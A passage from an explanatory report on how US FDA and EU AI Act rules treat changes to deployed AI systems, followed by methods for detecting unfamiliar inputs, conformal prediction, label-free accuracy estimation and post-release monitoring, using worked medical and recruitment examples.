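A modified system that passes all its tests may still need new approval before anyone can sell it. In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, which the manufacturer needs FDA authorisation to market. In the European Union, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Neither regime requires new approval for every later change, because companies would put off fixing faults if it did, but it is hard to decide which changes can go ahead without approval.

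### Change control plans for US medical devices

A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily meet the second condition, so a company that retrained its alert every year might have to apply every year. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer instead include a change control plan in its application, setting out future changes and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can later make those changes without applying again.

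The FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers what an AI device's plan should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol has four components. The last column below shows what a manufacturer might write for an imaginary intensive-care alert.

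| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, how often it may happen, whether software or a person carries it out, and whether it applies everywhere or at one site | Retrain once a year to reduce false alarms; a person releases the update to all hospitals |
| Protocol: data | How the company collects and labels data and keeps test data separate | New records from ten hospitals, three of which supply only test data |
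| Protocol: retraining | What may change, and what triggers retraining | Only the model's weights, after 20,000 new patient stays |
| Protocol: performance | Measures and pass marks, including for things the change should leave alone | At least a tenth fewer false alarms; sensitivity at most 3 points below the original |
| Protocol: updates | Release, notice to users, monitoring and going back to an earlier version | Release notes for every hospital; the old version stays available |
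| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Fewer interruptions, but a risk of missing patients of a kind that is rare in the new data |

If the company compares each update only with the version before it, small losses can add up unnoticed. Suppose the alert starts with a sensitivity of 80%, and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points. After five updates the sensitivity could be 70%, even though every update passed. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the version just before it, which would reveal the decline.

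If an update fails to meet its acceptance criteria because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and not release the update. It must also follow the protocol as written. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains its ventilator software for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different method than planned to establish the correct answers it tests against. The plan covers the change, but the company needs a new application because it didn't test the change in the agreed way. The guidance is not binding, but under US law a device that departs from its authorised plan can become illegal to sell.

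### Which changes a plan can authorise

According to Brown and Szewczyk, the planned changes should be specific, limited and verifiable. A plan might cover changes that improve accuracy, add equipment that supplies the same kind of input, or improve performance for a defined group of patients. The FDA illustrates the limits with six imaginary devices, four of which appear below.

| Device | Change the plan allowed | Change that needed a new application |
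|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects instability as it begins | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A claim that it predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary-care clinicians | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
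| Shoulder ultrasound assistant for adults and children | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subset of those children |
| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs in the same images |

Some of the changes in the last column failed only because the company hadn't listed them. The ultrasound device was already for children, for example, so its maker could perhaps have planned for better performance in some of them. A plan can't include a new intended use, because the law requires every change in it to stay within the existing one. The FDA also expects changes to stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for, because it would find most changes to the indications hard to assess in advance. It makes occasional exceptions,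 such as naming an additional device that the software can work with.

This limit is sensible. A company can set a pass mark for reducing false alarms in intensive care because it knows the patients, the inputs and what staff do with an alarm. To set one for general wards, it would first have to find out how all three differ there. If the intended use of the imaginary hospital's alert covers only intensive care, the alert would therefore need a new application for general wards, however well its maker had planned the retraining. CLEW Medical filed a new application when it widened the intended use of its instability software.

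Once the FDA has authorised an alert for general wards, a plan can allow different updates at different sites, as long as it describes the local conditions that justify them. A manufacturer could then adjust the alert to each hospital's patients without a separate application for each one.

Another rule stops planned changes from spreading unreviewed to other products. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, they must compare their own device with the version the FDA originally reviewed. They can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

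### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

These plans suit a device with a narrow job and a measurable error rate. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which do not use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other content. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

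The paper proposes judging risk along two axes. One is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sets out in four levels. The pharmacy chain's assistant could fall under any of them:

- Non-directive: it explains what a medicine is for.
- Action-directing: it tells a parent how much of a medicine to give.
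- Action-taking under supervision: it prepares a change to a prescription, and a health professional approves it.
- Fully autonomous: it changes the prescription itself.

A wrong answer about a skin moisturiser would usually do less harm than one about a blood thinner, so the same assistant can occupy several positions on the grid. According to the paper, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a dosing instruction less directive. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees but asks for positive criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could place similar products differently. It also wants the FDA to count both the harm of sending people to hospital unnecessarily and the harm of failing to send those who need to go.

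Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also doesn't explain which functions are medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing low, moderate and high risk classes. A pharmacy chain could not yet use the FDA's paper to work out what to submit.

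Business and the FDA may also disagree about products for patients. The Chamber objects to presuming that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It would rather consider whether adequate safeguards come between the output and a clinical decision. This is a better test than whether the user is a patient or a clinician. Under it, a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment could face lighter requirements than one that changes a dose. But the clinician is often the safeguard, so the FDA has good reason to require a new application for a patient version of the skin-lesion software.

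### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

The FDA takes some inspiration for evaluation before sale from how physicians train and qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, which are reusable sets of questions and cases. Clinical confirmation would follow, for example by running the device on past patients' data, holding a silent trial, or having it interview actors who play patients. Lenz argues that this amounts to the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse people. She adds that manufacturers first need to know how to specify what a generative device should do, because the pass marks depend on that.

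The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to refer them. This is a good objection, because an examiner can assume that a doctor who passes a hard question about kidney disease also knows many easier things, but that assumption is much less safe for a language model.

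The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade is easier to defend for a tool whose mistakes a clinician will notice the same day than for one that recommends doses to parents at home.

Many of these devices also run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it at any time. According to Covington, the discussion paper makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product and asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates. It suggests contracts and technical controls. For instance, the pharmacy chain could require a month's notice and keep using the old version until it had tested the new one.

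The FDA also proposes letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could refer to in their applications. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with the maker of a drug capsule, who may want to keep its recipe from the drug company but can disclose it to the regulator. Such a file would help the FDA understand the model, but it could not replace testing the finished assistant, whose prompt, tools and filters come from someone else.

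The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health-care provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is reasonable for the model and its updates, which a hospital can rarely inspect. It is less convincing when a hospital uses a tool on patients it was not meant for or removes the staff who were checking it. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

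### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act covers many fields besides medicine. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes some in employment, education and law enforcement. The provider is normally the company that puts the system on the market. Three articles govern later changes:

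- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. It makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment.
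- Article 25 makes another company the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last rule can give a customer unexpected legal duties. Schnurr explains that the original provider must then cooperate with the new provider by supplying information and reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a term would have to pass a conformity assessment without a right under this provision to the information it needs. Component suppliers have a separate duty to help, without this exemption, and it is unclear which rule prevails when a company is both the original provider and a component supplier.

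The idea of substantial modification draws on the EU's general guide to product rules. Under that guide, a company doing a new assessment of a changed product can keep tests and documents for aspects that the change does not affect. The guide's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial when it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures.

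Companies now have until late 2027 or 2028 to comply with the Act's high-risk rules, longer than the Act first gave them. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to fixed starting dates instead of making the rules depend on when standards and guidance were ready. This change became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its promised guidelines on substantial modification, although the European Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

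### Five changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr tests the definition on the retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the main case, the personnel department also starts using the software to choose existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings. Nobody had trained or tested the original model on such data, and promotion is a separate use on the Act's list. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. The retailer made them, so it would become the provider and need a new conformity assessment.

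In the other four cases only one thing changes, and the answer is less clear.

| Change | Who makes it | Why it may be substantial | Why it may not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for every job the company advertises | Retailer | The assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs | Recruitment is still the listed use, and the software is the same |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Accuracy may change for some demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the assessment may have planned for retraining |
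| Changing scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Different people get interviews | The vendor supplied these settings and may have assessed their range |
| Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly | The assessment may have anticipated replacements |

The first of these has the strongest case for a new assessment, because the vendor's evidence concerns a particular set of skills and running the finance department requires others. Whether the new language model needs one depends largely on what "anticipated" means. The initial assessment would contain a real plan for the change if it included a commitment to repeat specified tests, with pass marks for each group of applicants. A statement that the vendor may install newer models gives no indication of how a future model will rank applicants.

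A vendor can give its customers more freedom later by defining the software's purpose broadly at the start and having it assessed for all jobs and a wide range of settings. But the vendor must then produce evidence for all of those uses before its first sale, so some vendors will prefer a narrow purpose and leave any reassessment to customers.

Schnurr warns that reading "substantial" very broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. He suggests that routine updates should normally be exempt, perhaps with a periodic check on their combined effect. The check would be useful because updates that each look minor can add up to serious harm. If five yearly updates each lowered the share of older applicants on the shortlist by one percentage point, from 20% to 15% in total, a quarter of the older applicants who would have been interviewed would lose their interviews.

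### A new purpose without a technical change

A company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only wrote a prompt template. It is less clear whether this applies when personnel staff use a company-wide assistant to summarise CVs and then start asking it to compare candidates. The Act lets a provider treat some systems with a listed use as not high-risk if they only prepare material for an assessment, but market authorities can overrule that judgement. A summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could affect the outcome as much as a low score.

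Schnurr gives a similar example of university lecturers who have an AI assistant draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark students' work by hand against those answers. Treating every such university as a provider of high-risk AI would place a heavy burden on a common use. A reasonable dividing line would be whether the assistant's output normally determines the result, as it does when markers follow a wrong sample answer without checking it.

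The same article could apply to the pharmacy chain. If giving medical advice makes its assistant a medical device that an outside body must assess, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it never changed the model's weights. The rule is harder to apply to agents, because an agent could begin ranking job applicants without anyone deciding to give it that purpose.

### An approved update that disturbs other systems

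All these rules ask whether one system has changed. Schnurr's second example has four, from different vendors, which a hospital has connected:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B advises on anaesthetic doses during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward afterwards. It uses a lower alarm threshold for System A's high-risk patients and a higher one for its low-risk patients, which reduces false alarms.
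- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ratings that Systems B and C now receive no longer mean what they did when those systems were tested.

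Suppose the update correctly lowers the estimated risk of 100 elderly patients, moving them from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, and ten of them still deteriorate after surgery. If System C catches eight of those ten at the low threshold it uses for high-risk patients, but only five at the high threshold it uses for low-risk patients, the hospital misses three more patients than before, even though System A has improved and System C is unchanged. Other patients may move into the high-risk group and benefit, so the overall effect could be good or bad, and the hospital cannot tell which by testing System A alone.

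It is also unclear who should have checked. System A's vendor may not know that System C uses its ratings, and System C's vendor may not know that the ratings have changed. The Act requires suppliers of components to a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give, but as Schnurr points out, it contains little about how companies should tell each other about modifications. FDA change control plans don't fully solve the problem either, because their impact assessment covers effects on the device's other functions, and these are four separate products.

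Only the hospital can see all four systems. It could use its contracts to require notice of every update, then run the updated System A silently to count how many patients change groups and identify which alarms System C would add or lose. If it finds a problem, it can ask System C's vendor to reset the thresholds before the update goes live.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out an update on real users. Article 60 allows such testing for high-risk systems if it meets requirements that include a test plan, registration, informed consent and oversight by the authorities. If a vendor simply moves a random half of its customers to a new version, regulators may treat this as releasing the modified system.

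### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The AI Act also places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, separately from its rules for high-risk systems. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes such a model becomes the provider of the resulting model if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such changes are hard to measure, the guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as a proxy. The company becomes a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

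A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 50 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴ operations.

| Further training of the 50-billion-weight model | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pharmacy conversations of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% |
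| 3.3 billion tokens | 10²¹ | 0.03% |
| 3.3 trillion tokens (the threshold) | 10²⁴ | 33% |

The pharmacy chain would have to train on more than 100,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Very few companies that adapt a model for their own business will come close to it.

Compute is a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and two companies that do the same training will get roughly the same figure. Large amounts of further training are also more likely to give a model broad new abilities. A test based on behaviour would need agreement about which behaviours count and how much change is significant, and it could bring thousands of small businesses under rules meant for the developers of large models.

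But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Training on a few thousand ordinary examples made Qwen3-8B much less safe. Other changes, such as a new system prompt, a connection to customer records or a weaker filter, use no training compute. A modifier far below the threshold can therefore produce a much less safe model without taking on a model provider's duties. The original developer may not know the new version exists.

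The gap is smaller for high-risk uses, because the two sets of rules apply independently. A company far below the compute threshold can still be the provider of a high-risk system and have to pass a conformity assessment. The threshold leaves a larger gap for products that are not high-risk, such as a general chatbot that no longer refuses some of the requests it used to refuse. It would make sense to keep the compute threshold for the full set of duties and expect anyone who releases a fine-tuned model to repeat a short set of safety tests, which would cost far less than becoming a provider.

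A company that modifies a model only for its own use may have no provider duties, even above the threshold. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal use if it isn't essential to a product or service for others, doesn't affect people's rights and doesn't involve a model with systemic risk. Schnurr notes that the first condition is vague. For example, a model that sorts documents in the back office can gradually become essential to what customers receive.

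### How the rules compare

The regimes differ most over who has to act when a customer, rather than the original developer, makes the change.

| | What triggers new duties | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device | A new intended use, or a change outside an authorised plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | A new application; for a planned change, the tests and pass marks in the plan |
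| EU high-risk system | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose | Whoever makes the change | A new conformity assessment, which can reuse tests of unaffected aspects |
| EU system that becomes high-risk | A new purpose, even without a technical change | Whoever changes the purpose | A first conformity assessment |
| EU general-purpose model | A significant change, with more than a third of the original training compute as the proxy | Whoever modifies the model | An estimate of the compute used for the original and for the modification |

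If the hospital itself retrains its alert for general wards, it probably becomes the alert's provider under EU law, as long as the alert is a high-risk system and the first assessment covered only intensive care. It would then need records of how the vendor built and tested the original, so it should ask for them before retraining. The FDA's guidance on change control plans is for manufacturers, so a US hospital that wants an authorised ward version would do better to ask the vendor to apply for one, and to offer the vendor its own ward data for the tests.

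The regimes may also differ when the software stays the same but the hospital cuts the post of the specialist nurse who reviewed every alarm. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Schnurr lists changes to that oversight among those that could affect compliance. The FDA's test for a new application concerns changes to the device, which does not include the nurse.

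## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and decline after release

An approval covers a system in the setting where it passed its tests, but the software usually accepts inputs from outside that setting. An adult ward may take in a 15-year-old, or a new thermometer may send readings in Fahrenheit. The simplest protection is a set of fixed rules. The hospital's alert could withhold its score if the patient is under 18, if a temperature is above 45 degrees or if the last blood pressure reading is more than 12 hours old. Such rules rarely raise false alarms, but they cover only the differences that somebody thought to list. Developers add detectors of out-of-distribution inputs to catch others.

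### How detectors work, and how confident errors get past them

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the most common detector flags an input when the highest probability is low. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this measures whether the model can separate the possible answers, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A familiar photograph can leave the model unsure because it shows two objects. A model that only separates cats from dogs can confidently label an airplane "cat" if the airplane shares a feature that the model uses to tell the two animals apart. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

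A model can even be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a model was trained to identify surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Its average confidence in "grasper" predictions was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments in pig kidney operations. Detectors based on confidence had an average AUC of 0.34 on the pig images, which is worse than guessing.

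Another kind of detector measures how far the model's internal activity on an input is from its activity on the training data. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much each internal feature normally varies. Suppose the training inputs average 0 on two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An input at (4, 0) then has a distance of 4, while one at (0, 4) has a distance of 1.

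A distance detector can flag a confident error if the model represents whatever makes the input unusual. Training doesn't reward the model for representing differences that don't matter for its task. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs produced much the same activity as the cats, and the distance detector's AUC was 0.54, close to chance (0.5). Measuring distance only along the most useful features helps, but choosing them depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which a developer doesn't have in advance.

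Developers can also train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which then works for inputs that resemble those examples. When Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar class, it recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble doing the same for hamsters and mice. Training the main model to be unsure about outside examples can also reduce its accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

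Some detectors that use such classifiers to flag unfamiliar inputs are useful, but Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed, which is right if the aim is a guarantee. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical image datasets. On unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, the best detector, which combines distances from many layers, had an average AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the next best and 0.53 for plain confidence.

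The 0.96 should be interpreted with care because the winning detector separated the images almost perfectly when they came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different type of cell from the familiar scanner and institution. A hospital using it would probably get a warning about a new scanner, but might get none about a tumour type that was new to the model.

A detector that works well with one model may work less well with another, even if both models do the same job. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tried 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network, each trained differently, and found that no detector was best for all of them. Detection improved as the versions became more accurate, up to the standard version's 76%, and then declined slightly. A developer who retrains a model for higher accuracy therefore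 has to retest its detector. To help with the choice of detector, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, predict a shortlist of suitable ones from the geometry of a model's internal features, without any unfamiliar data.

For a system that controls a machine, how soon a detector raises the alarm also matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The detector that was best at detecting changes in the lander's physics had a trade-off in how soon it raised the alarm.

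### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are out of scope. A detector that catches 95% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest flags 95 inputs correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The second row below uses a catch rate closer to the one Li and colleagues measured for confidence.

| Detector | Out-of-scope inputs caught | Out-of-scope inputs missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
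|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 5% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Catches 40%, 5% false alarms | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7% |
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |

Reducing false alarms helps most here, because 99% of inputs are in scope. Fixed rules should therefore handle whatever they can before the detector runs.

Even a weak detector can show that the inputs as a whole have changed. If the out-of-scope share rises from 1% to 10%, the detector in the second row flags about 85 of every 1,000 inputs, up from about 54. That increase is far larger than chance would explain, although most of the flags are still wrong.

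### What to do with a flagged case

The system can abstain, pass the case to a person or use a simpler method. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 590 flags in the first row, the review takes 49 hours. Reviewers may also start to dismiss flags if they find that five in six are false. A hospital short of staff might do better to fall back on the early-warning score that its nurses calculated by hand before it had the alert. The screen has to show clearly that the alert has produced no score, since a nurse could mistake a blank for a low risk. The pharmacy chain could send flagged questions to a pharmacist during the day and show a fixed message with an emergency number at night.

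For familiar inputs, a developer can choose how often the system abstains by measuring its errors at different levels of confidence. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recommend this method, called selective classification. Labelled cases determine a confidence threshold λ such that, with high probability:

P(answer is correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ the accuracy required

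Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, but only 14 of the 700 in which its confidence is at least 0.9. If it answers only those 700, its error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and people handle the other 300. The threshold needs a margin for chance, and that margin shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows. On tissue images, Mehrtens and colleagues could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 labelled images than with 1,000. The guarantee covers only data like the labelled cases, so the confident "grasper" answer would still pass the threshold.

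### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. To get 90% coverage from a program that identifies skin conditions, a hospital would:

1. Collect 99 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct condition.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.8.
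4. For each new patient, list every condition with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model gives a new patient's three likeliest conditions 55%, 30% and 10%, the set contains the first two.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the proof. The proof's only assumption about the data is that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With n old cases and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof also holds for poor models, but they produce larger sets.

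The 90% is an average over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the sets contain the right answer for 92% of white patients, who make up 95% of the total, and for only 62% of Black patients, yet overall coverage is still just over 90%. In their own skin experiment, the sets covered common moles too often and melanoma too rarely. The method is also little help when there are only two possible answers, because a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" is no use to a doctor.

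The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a cut-off gives 95% coverage for patients under 70 and 70% for older ones. Average coverage is 90% if a fifth of the patients are 70 or older, but 80% in a hospital where three fifths are that old. Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each old score an importance weight before finding the cut-off. They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Coverage averaged 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more from trial to trial, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

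Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift themselves, so they knew the right weights. A hospital has to estimate them, and *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known. Weighting also cannot help if the same measurements now carry a different risk, but new labelled cases can. Mehrtens and colleagues tested tissue images from clinics that had supplied no training data, and restored coverage by recalculating the cut-off from 1,000 labelled images from those clinics.

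In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease that were trained on records from a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on other patients from the same dataset. On 97 patients in Boston, prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 21% to 25% of the time. This was a deliberately harsh test, since the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from Vellore.

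The sets themselves often gave no warning. Three of the five models returned a single answer for at least 94% of the Boston patients, as a reliable model might. Another returned an empty set for more than half of them, which staff would have noticed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring a released system's accuracy normally requires knowing the correct answers. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a way to estimate accuracy on new cases without them. Their method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled cases from the old setting. If the model got 10% of those wrong, the analyst finds the confidence level that 10% of them fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of the new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate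 as those of earlier methods.

Like reweighting, estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data works only under an assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that even an analyst who knows the change is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which, can't determine the error rate this way, because the same new inputs are compatible with both and the two imply different error rates.

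Evaluators can also estimate accuracy from the agreement between models, using the method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets. It scored each method on how well it ranked a group of models by their true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is exactly backwards.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
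|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-performing subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

On the two medical datasets, a hospital that chose a model by agreement would tend to pick a worse one. Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are an important cause of failures in subgroups. For example, models that associate blond hair with women tend to misclassify blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

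Newer methods have done better on some medical images. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for three moves from one hospital to another, with correlations of up to 0.943. A correlation of 0.943 means that only one neighbouring pair of the six was in the wrong order. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces a tool that cut the error in estimated accuracy by 36% compared with existing methods. The tool is designed mainly for changes in how images are taken and, according to the paper, can inform safe deployment but not guarantee it. A drop in any of these estimates is a reason to collect labels, but a steady estimate doesn't show that accuracy has held up.

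### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

Checks on inputs are the quickest. The hospital can count missing readings, track patients' ages and log the software version of every device. But detecting a change in the inputs gives little indication of how much harm it does. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but coverage of the conformal sets fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. The size of the measured shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

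How much a model depended on one input was a better guide to its decline. In the worst-hit task, a single input accounted for 54% of the total importance of all inputs. There were exceptions, including a task that lost only 0.1 points even though the figure was 43%. The pattern was also much weaker for neural networks than for the type of decision-tree model that Lee mainly studied. This measure can help a team decide which systems to watch most closely, but not which ones are safe. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead uses disagreement between models to flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. Its proof depends on assumptions about how the data changed.

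Outputs are nearly as quick to check. A daily count of the women flagged by Mia, the breast-screening program, would have shown the jump in flags after the X-ray machines' software upgrade. But a count can stay level while accuracy falls, as when the hospital's alert misses twice as many patients yet sounds almost as often.

Only outcomes show whether the system is still right, and they may arrive late. Deaths and transfers enter the hospital's records within days, but a cancer that a screening program missed may not be found for years. There may also be few outcomes. Suppose 20 ward patients deteriorate each month and the alert should catch 80% of them. The table shows how often each of two rules would raise a concern.

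| Rule | If the alert still catches 80% | If it now catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer caught out of 20 (one month) | 3% of the time | 58% |
| 41 or fewer caught out of 60 (three months) | 2% | 93% |

The hospital could use both, with the monthly rule prompting a closer look and the three-month rule prompting action. But it needs to limit how often it tests or adjust for repeated testing. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% lowers the yearly chance to 5%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of such tests, and its list of open problems includes the scarcity of labels and the difficulty of finding the affected subgroups.

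The alert also changes the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients who trigger an alarm would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment saves 20 of them. The records will then count only 20 of the 100 alarms as correct, so successful treatment makes the alert look less accurate. If the developer retrains the alert on those records, it will underestimate the risk to such patients. The alert can also look too accurate if a doctor moves a patient to intensive care because of an alarm, since the transfer counts as a correct prediction.

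Recording what staff did after each alarm helps separate these effects. If the hospital introduces the alert one ward at a time, the wards still waiting for it also provide a comparison.

When monitoring shows a decline, someone has to find the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports that most correction methods apply a fixed remedy without examining the cause. If the ward's thermometers read half a degree low, the hospital should repair them. If it retrained the alert on the low readings instead, the alert would be wrong again once the thermometers were replaced.

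### Assistants that acquire new uses or keep learning

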